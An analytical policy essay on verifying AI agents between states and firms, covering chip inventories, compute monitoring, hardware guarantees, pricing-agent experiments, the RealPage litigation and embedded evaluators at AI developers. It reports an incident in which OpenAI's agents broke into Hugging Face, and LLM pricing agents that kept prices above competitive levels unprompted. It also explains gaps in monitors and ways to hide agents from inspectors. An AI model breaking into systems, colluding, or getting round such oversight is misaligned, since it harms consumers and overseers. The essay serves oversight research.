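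Suppose factory records show that A has bought 100,000 advanced chips, and inspectors count 98,000 at declared sites. B knows that 2,000 are missing. Those may be too few to train a leading model, but they are enough to run 250 copies of an agent if each copy needs eight chips.

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements are about training, which takes huge numbers of chips. In *Part III*, the last of three reports on building guarantees into AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain that a state would have to compromise many chips to break rules on developing AI. It would need to compromise only a few to break rules on using or fine-tuning a model, although doing so on a large scale would take more. Getting a powerful model out of the protected system might take just one. An inventory that is good enough for an agreement on training could therefore miss everything A needs for an attack by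 agents.

Testing a sample of chips has the same limitation. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors take apart one in every 1,000 finished chips. If a factory had tampered with 1,000 chips, inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. If it had tampered with ten, the chance would be 1%.

Compute monitoring tracks what chips are doing. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from a cluster's power use, network traffic and similar signs with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, though nobody has systematically tested it on operators who are trying to fool it. Even 95% accuracy may produce many false alarms. If 100 out of 10,000 computing jobs are secret training runs and the software is right about 95% of jobs of either kind, it will flag 95 of the secret runs and 495 of the other jobs, so only 16% of its alarms will be correct.

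Recognising an agent at work would be harder still. A data centre running A's defensive agent and one running an offensive copy would probably show much the same pattern of power and traffic. A machine with eight advanced chips uses only about as much electricity as a few kitchen ovens. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off their chips if inspectors cannot tell whether the chips are doing something forbidden. Governments that depend on agents for defence would find this rule hard to accept, and it would apply only to chips that inspectors know about.

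None of these methods would find human hackers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends whistleblower programmes, which would still work if A spread its computing over many small sites. An insider could also tell B about hackers or a contractor, but B cannot count on having an insider. But B does not need to find every alternative. If A's leaders could gain 10 from an attack with their best agent and only 2 with the hackers and small machines they have left, good coverage of the large sites makes a war less attractive even with gaps. Such coverage helps only if A's best agent cannot run on those small machines, which is doubtful once A has a copy of it.

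Past treaties give some idea of who would do the inspecting. Two groups of researchers studied a database of 99 inspection arrangements from more than 30 arms-control agreements. In treaties between two countries, the countries inspected each other in 95% of the arrangements. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, reports that these inspectors mostly got close access to particular items, while inspectors from international bodies got access to whole areas. International bodies also carried out nine of the 13 challenge inspections, which investigate suspected violations.

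If A and B followed this pattern, B's inspectors could readily examine the declared agent but would find it hard to search for others. The two governments could negotiate broader access. They could also adopt a promise from old treaties between two countries, in which each side agreed not to interfere with the other's satellites and sometimes not to hide things from them.

For a treaty among many countries, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate that would continuously monitor electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. It would visit sites when something looked wrong, and certain anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically. They want automatic inspections because governments have tended not to demand inspections of a country with a powerful ally. They also see difficulties that missile inspectors did not have. AI changes every 6 to 24 months, and people with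 the right skills can earn several times an inspector's salary in industry.

### How quickly A could change the agent

Even if B finds every agent in A, it still has to know how long they will stay unchanged. Rewriting an agent's standing instructions takes almost no effort, and the new text takes effect at the next run.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, costs more but still not much. Training a model on a text takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as having it read the text. Karvonen and colleagues report that models read three to five times as fast as they write, and that writing costs a few dollars per million tokens. Training on a million tokens should therefore also cost a few dollars. At $3 per million, fine-tuning on ten million tokens, about as much text as 75 novels, would cost $30 in computing. This rough estimate leaves out the cost of staff and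 of preparing the texts. Even if it is a hundred times too low, the total would be $3,000.

Switching to a different model can be quicker than fine-tuning if A already has one. Cai and colleagues note that a commercial provider might send a customer's request to another model because the usual one is busy. The switch then happens between requests, and the customer may never notice.

Rebuilding a missile force takes much longer. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which also put the inspectors in Votkinsk, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres by mid-1991. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and tested a missile that the treaty had banned 16 days later, but it did not send a launcher for such missiles abroad until April 2024, when one went to the Philippines. The test was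 quick because it used an existing naval missile, and a country preparing for war would probably have deployed launchers sooner. Still, the difference between years for missiles and minutes or days for an agent is very large.

Replacing A's agent responsibly would take more than the computing costs suggest. A new version might cut off the wrong machines in A's own networks, so A would want to test it first, perhaps for weeks. The case for a binding agent relies on the agent being hard to replace, so this delay should be counted. But A could avoid most of the delay by keeping the inspected agent running while preparing a changed copy somewhere else, which again makes B's safety depend on coverage.

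How quickly an agent can be replaced also determines how often B has to check. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, or a little over two per facility. A visit every five months makes sense if a violation takes months to prepare. An agent could change hundreds of times between two visits, so B would need continuous attestation reports, with visits as a backup. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international inspectorates already rely on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspect each other.

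A treaty could slow A down by requiring notice before it withdraws. The missile treaty required six months, and one published draft of an AI treaty would require twelve, during which the departing country would have to give up or disable its large computing clusters under supervision. Notice was useful for missiles because a country that obeyed the treaty until the last day would still have needed years to rebuild its force, whereas a government could replace an AI agent the same day. Unless the treaty also removes the hardware, notice gives B time to prepare its defences but does not make replacing the agent any harder, and a government planning a surprise attack would not give notice.

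Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees could make it harder to replace the inspected agent. A second processor would sit next to the AI chip, in an enclosure that detects tampering, and the chip would run only what this processor allows. A and B might agree that the chip will load only agents that both have signed. A would then need B's approval to change even one line of the agent's permanent instructions. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. Ansari also describes a related scheme in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal speed when its licence runs out.

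A and B would each fear that the other had hidden a weakness in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs of countries could each build a guarantee processor. Every device would contain both processors and shut down if they disagreed. Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. But Aarne and Petrie warn against letting one bloc build the other's guarantee processors, because the bloc that built them might use the licences to interfere with the other's chips.

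A would have a similar worry about needing B's signature. If hackers found a fault in A's defensive agent, A would have to tell its rival about it and wait for permission to fix it. The two sides could agree in advance to let A make certain urgent repairs alone, but each exception would also make it easier for A to change the agent for other reasons.

The technology is also years away. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the mechanism and another four years before enough chips have it, or five and a half to eight years in total. He fears that more countries will be making advanced chips by then, which would make it harder to require the mechanism in all advanced chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* says that current hardware can already protect a model's weights, but that full governance built into the chip is not yet available for most hardware.

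Ansari argues that such hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can see that someone has broken into it. Nuclear inspectors use this standard, which works for them because a state that breaks a seal usually still needs time to make a weapon. But A might need only minutes to attack after breaking into a device, so the attack could be under way by the time B saw the alarm. If the device destroyed itself first, A would have to start a copy of the agent on other chips, and how long that took would depend mainly on how many unguarded chips A had kept.

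## When the controllers are firms

State B needs hashes, seals and special chips because nobody can order state A to open its files. When a firm controls an agent, a court can usually order it to hand over its emails and minutes along with the agent's logs, and can make its managers answer questions under oath. Regulators can often demand documents before any trial. Employees can report wrongdoing to the authorities, and many countries forbid firms to punish them for it. Fearon's states cannot rely on each other's promises because no higher authority would enforce them, but firms are subject to courts and regulators.

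Compulsion also helps because honest controllers often refuse to open their files voluntarily. Suppose a court makes 1,000 firms open their files, and 300 of them have secretly agreed on prices. If the files prove it in 60% of those cases, investigators catch 180 firms. Of the 820 firms with clean files, 120 are guilty, so the chance that such a firm is guilty falls from 30% to about 15%. The search therefore helps to clear innocent firms, including those that would have refused to cooperate. A court can also let only the other side's lawyers read the files, so that a firm does not have to show its weaknesses to a competitor, a protection that A's ministry does not have against B's inspectors.

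### Two agents that kept prices high

Pricing is a useful case because the same high price can be lawful or unlawful depending on how firms arrived at it. Several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have recently adopted generative AI tools for pricing. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested what might happen when competitors do this. Two firms, each with an agent built on the language model GPT-4, competed for 300 periods. In each period, each agent set a price, saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents could communicate only through their prices. Nobody told them how customers respond to prices, or that the competitor was also a machine. Their instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention cooperating with a competitor.

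The demand formula in the experiment implies that a product costing $1 to make would sell for about $1.47 if the firms competed, and for $1.92 if one owner set both prices. Each firm would earn about 22 per period at $1.47 and 34 at $1.92. But a firm that cut its price to $1.67 while the other stayed at $1.92 would earn 41 in that period, so each firm is tempted to undercut. The temptation is weaker if the firm expects the other to retaliate, because both would then earn less for some time.

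Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One repeated that profit came first, and the other mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both sets, but they were much higher with the first, sometimes higher than a single owner would have charged, and total profits came close to the maximum possible. The main data are from winter 2023–24, but an August 2026 revision reports that the results also hold with the newer GPT-5.2.

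The agents' plans suggest a reason. Of the 88,419 sentences in them, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers ran an experiment that nobody could do on a sales manager. They reset runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set a price again. The agent set substantially higher prices.

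An investigator who inspected these agents would therefore learn a good deal about why prices stayed high, but much less about the firms, because neither had told its agent to worry about price wars. The instructions show only that both firms wanted profit. The version of the instructions that led to higher prices looks more innocent because it never mentions the competitor.

Technical choices that look harmless can have similar effects. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market where firms sell identical products and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Most ordinary learning algorithms drove prices down towards cost. Language-model agents kept prices high when they set a new price every period after reading a full history of both firms' prices. Prices moved towards competitive levels when both firms used a different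 set-up, in which agents read summaries of their own profits and chose a spread of possible prices only every 25 periods. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors must look at how a firm deploys its agent, as well as its prompt and model. But a firm might choose either set-up for ordinary reasons. The second, for example, needs far fewer paid queries to the model.

The high prices in both experiments also came from two agents interacting, so a firm could audit its own agent thoroughly and find nothing wrong. Reid and colleagues say no single organisation's controls can address such failures. But a court can order both firms to produce their agents and have experts run them against each other.

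### What competition law asks for

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that competition law generally requires an agreement. Scholars still debate who should be liable when no human intended to collude. Courts usually attribute to a firm what its employees know and do in their jobs. If a sales manager calls a competitor and they agree to charge $1.92, their firms have made an agreement. Nobody in the experiments did anything like this. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for their own results because of its legal meaning.

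High prices do not prove an agreement either. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, but the owners may have bought it just to save work.

The firm's other records could help show what it intended. Suppose a retailer tries both sets of instructions from the first experiment, sees that one keeps its competitor's prices high, and adopts it for that reason. Its agent would look identical to that of a retailer that had picked the same instructions without any test. Only the test results and the managers' emails would distinguish the two retailers, and a court could obtain those records. The court would then know the retailer's purpose, though it might still find no agreement, because the competitor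 had not agreed to anything.

If the law punishes only what managers knew, they have a reason not to run such tests. Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal enforcement at the US Justice Department, pushed against this in 2026 remarks quoted by Fish and colleagues. He said that "'The model did it' is not compliance", and that a company needs someone who understands how its pricing technology works. On this approach, investigators would ask whether managers tried to find out what their agent was doing, which is easier to establish than what they secretly hoped for. Finding out may still be hard for them. Kolt (2025) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that ordinary monitoring might not work for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed.

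Firms should not try to solve the problem by letting each other inspect their agents. Programs that read each other could help two competitors keep prices high, just as they could help two states keep the peace. One American law firm advises clients not to publish anything about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might see publication as a message to competitors.

### The RealPage litigation

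RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes two kinds of alleged agreement by the landlords, one to share confidential data through the software and one to use the software to align their prices.

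Inspecting the software could confirm part of this. It could show that confidential information about one landlord's leases affected the rents recommended to another, and that rules called guardrails overrode the model in ways that tended to raise rents. To argue that people knew the software would align prices, the department cited what they had said. RealPage and the landlords had explained the product with a saying about a rising tide lifting every ship, and competing landlords had discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's user meetings.

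The department and RealPage settled in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. No court therefore decided whether the allegations against RealPage were true. Many of the terms restrict the software in ways that an inspector could check without knowing anyone's motives. With narrow exceptions, the software may not use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models only on confidential data that are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Any limit on how far a rent can fall must apply equally to how far it can rise.

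Other terms deal with people. RealPage may not discuss with landlords pricing strategies based on confidential data. A monitor will watch the company for three years, which the department can extend by up to 18 months. The department may also inspect the company's documents and interview its employees, and RealPage must help it with its claims against the remaining landlords. State B could hardly expect such help from a company that had supplied state A's agent.

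In a separate case brought by renters, a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval in October 2026 to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and property managers, who deny wrongdoing, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*. The renters' claims against RealPage continue. Four years after ProPublica published its investigation of the software, litigation has led to payments and new rules, but the RealPage settlements include no court finding about what anyone intended. The new rules would also not restrict the agents in the first experiment, which saw only each other's posted prices and had no confidential data to share.

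### Proving restraint within a boundary

Instead of waiting for a court, a firm could try to prove its restraint to customers. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a seller and a buyer who each delegate to an agent. The seller promises to leave the buyer a share η of the product's value, and the buyer insists on a share σ. Each agent makes its own estimate of that value, m_S for the seller and m_B for the buyer. They trade only if:

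(1 − η) × m_S ≤ (1 − σ) × m_B

Suppose both shares are 20%, but the seller's agent values the product at 110 and the buyer's at 100. The seller asks for 88 and the buyer will pay at most 80. They don't trade, although both agents followed the same rule honestly. The buyer may suspect the seller of breaking its promise. The seller could answer with technical evidence, such as a hardware attestation that a particular program set the price.

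| What the seller proves | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Its owner authorised this pricing rule | What else the owner intends but never wrote down |
| The agent used only the declared kinds of data | Whether the data were accurate |
| The promised rule produced this price | Whether the rule is fair |
| The agent's estimate really was 110 | Whether the product is worth 110 |

A claim about the price may depend on all of the first three proofs, in which case their gaps compound. In Xie's benchmark, if each proof covers 90% of what it should, the three together cover only about 73%.

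Even so, the proof can benefit both sides. In one of Xie's examples, which uses invented numbers, a seller that cannot prove anything sets whatever price it likes, so the buyer protects itself by demanding at least 25% of the value. Once the seller can prove that it follows a restrained pricing rule, it does better by adopting one, and the buyer lowers its demand to 5%. The seller's payoff rises by 29% before subtracting the cost of the proof. But evidence of the seller's high estimate might only persuade the buyer to pay more.

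Xie concludes that such evidence can separate restraint from cheap talk only "inside a clearly defined boundary". The open questions in the table lie outside it. Within the boundary, the buyer, much like B facing a binding agent, is protected from one kind of harm whatever the other side wants. But a cartel could also fit inside the boundary. Two sellers could each give a genuine proof that they follow a rule of matching the other's price, while the price stayed at $1.92.

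### Outsiders inside AI developers

AI developers are controllers as well, and their decisions about training and safety affect everyone who uses their agents. In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a voluntary White House accord and pledged in it to work with external auditors or evaluators.

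An evaluator who only tests a finished model is in a similar position to B's inspectors. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every system it runs and how it responds to warning signs. Apollo is right that tests of a model cannot show what managers did with a warning, though it evaluates AI systems and so benefits from demand for evaluators.

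Anthropic has published the more detailed arrangement. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR does not need permission to publish, but Anthropic can ask it to remove narrow categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then explain publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

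Researchers with this access can learn about some decisions by asking the people who made them. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosafety organisation, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with the company, and Anthropic will fund its evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

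OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November for a first phase of evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which sets a lower standard.

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which carries CNBC's reporting, quotes one of them saying former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, such fear would make it harder for evaluators to learn about decisions,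 since much of what they need to know is in people's heads.

An Illinois measure, SB 315, requires annual audits, which would not depend on a developer's goodwill. How much the auditors learn about a company's decisions will depend on whether they can question staff and read internal records as well as test models. Even with full access, they may not change what the company does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little consideration when deciding what to build. The Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating AI developers across the industry, can compel them to produce documents, which an invited evaluator cannot do.

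### What stays out of reach

If a manager asks the company's lawyers whether its pricing agent might be breaking the law, their exchange may be the best record of what the firm knew, but legal privilege normally keeps it even from a court. Courts make an exception when a client sought the advice in order to commit a crime, though investigators first need some evidence of that. METR's reports on Anthropic may also lack this kind of record.

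Some decisions leave no record. Two managers may settle something over lunch and, a year later, sincerely remember it differently under oath. Managers may also never decide anything. If margins rise after a firm installs an agent and nobody asks why, a court may find no plan to keep prices high because nobody made one.

A firm that works for a state may be beyond most of these powers. Suppose A's defence ministry secretly hires the developer of its network-defence agent to build an offensive one as well. A's courts might refuse, on national security grounds, to make the developer disclose the contract, and B's courts have little power over people and files in A. An independent evaluator working inside the developer might come across the ministry's instructions. But the ministry is a customer, and under terms like those between Anthropic and METR, the developer could ask the evaluator to leave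 customer data out of its report.
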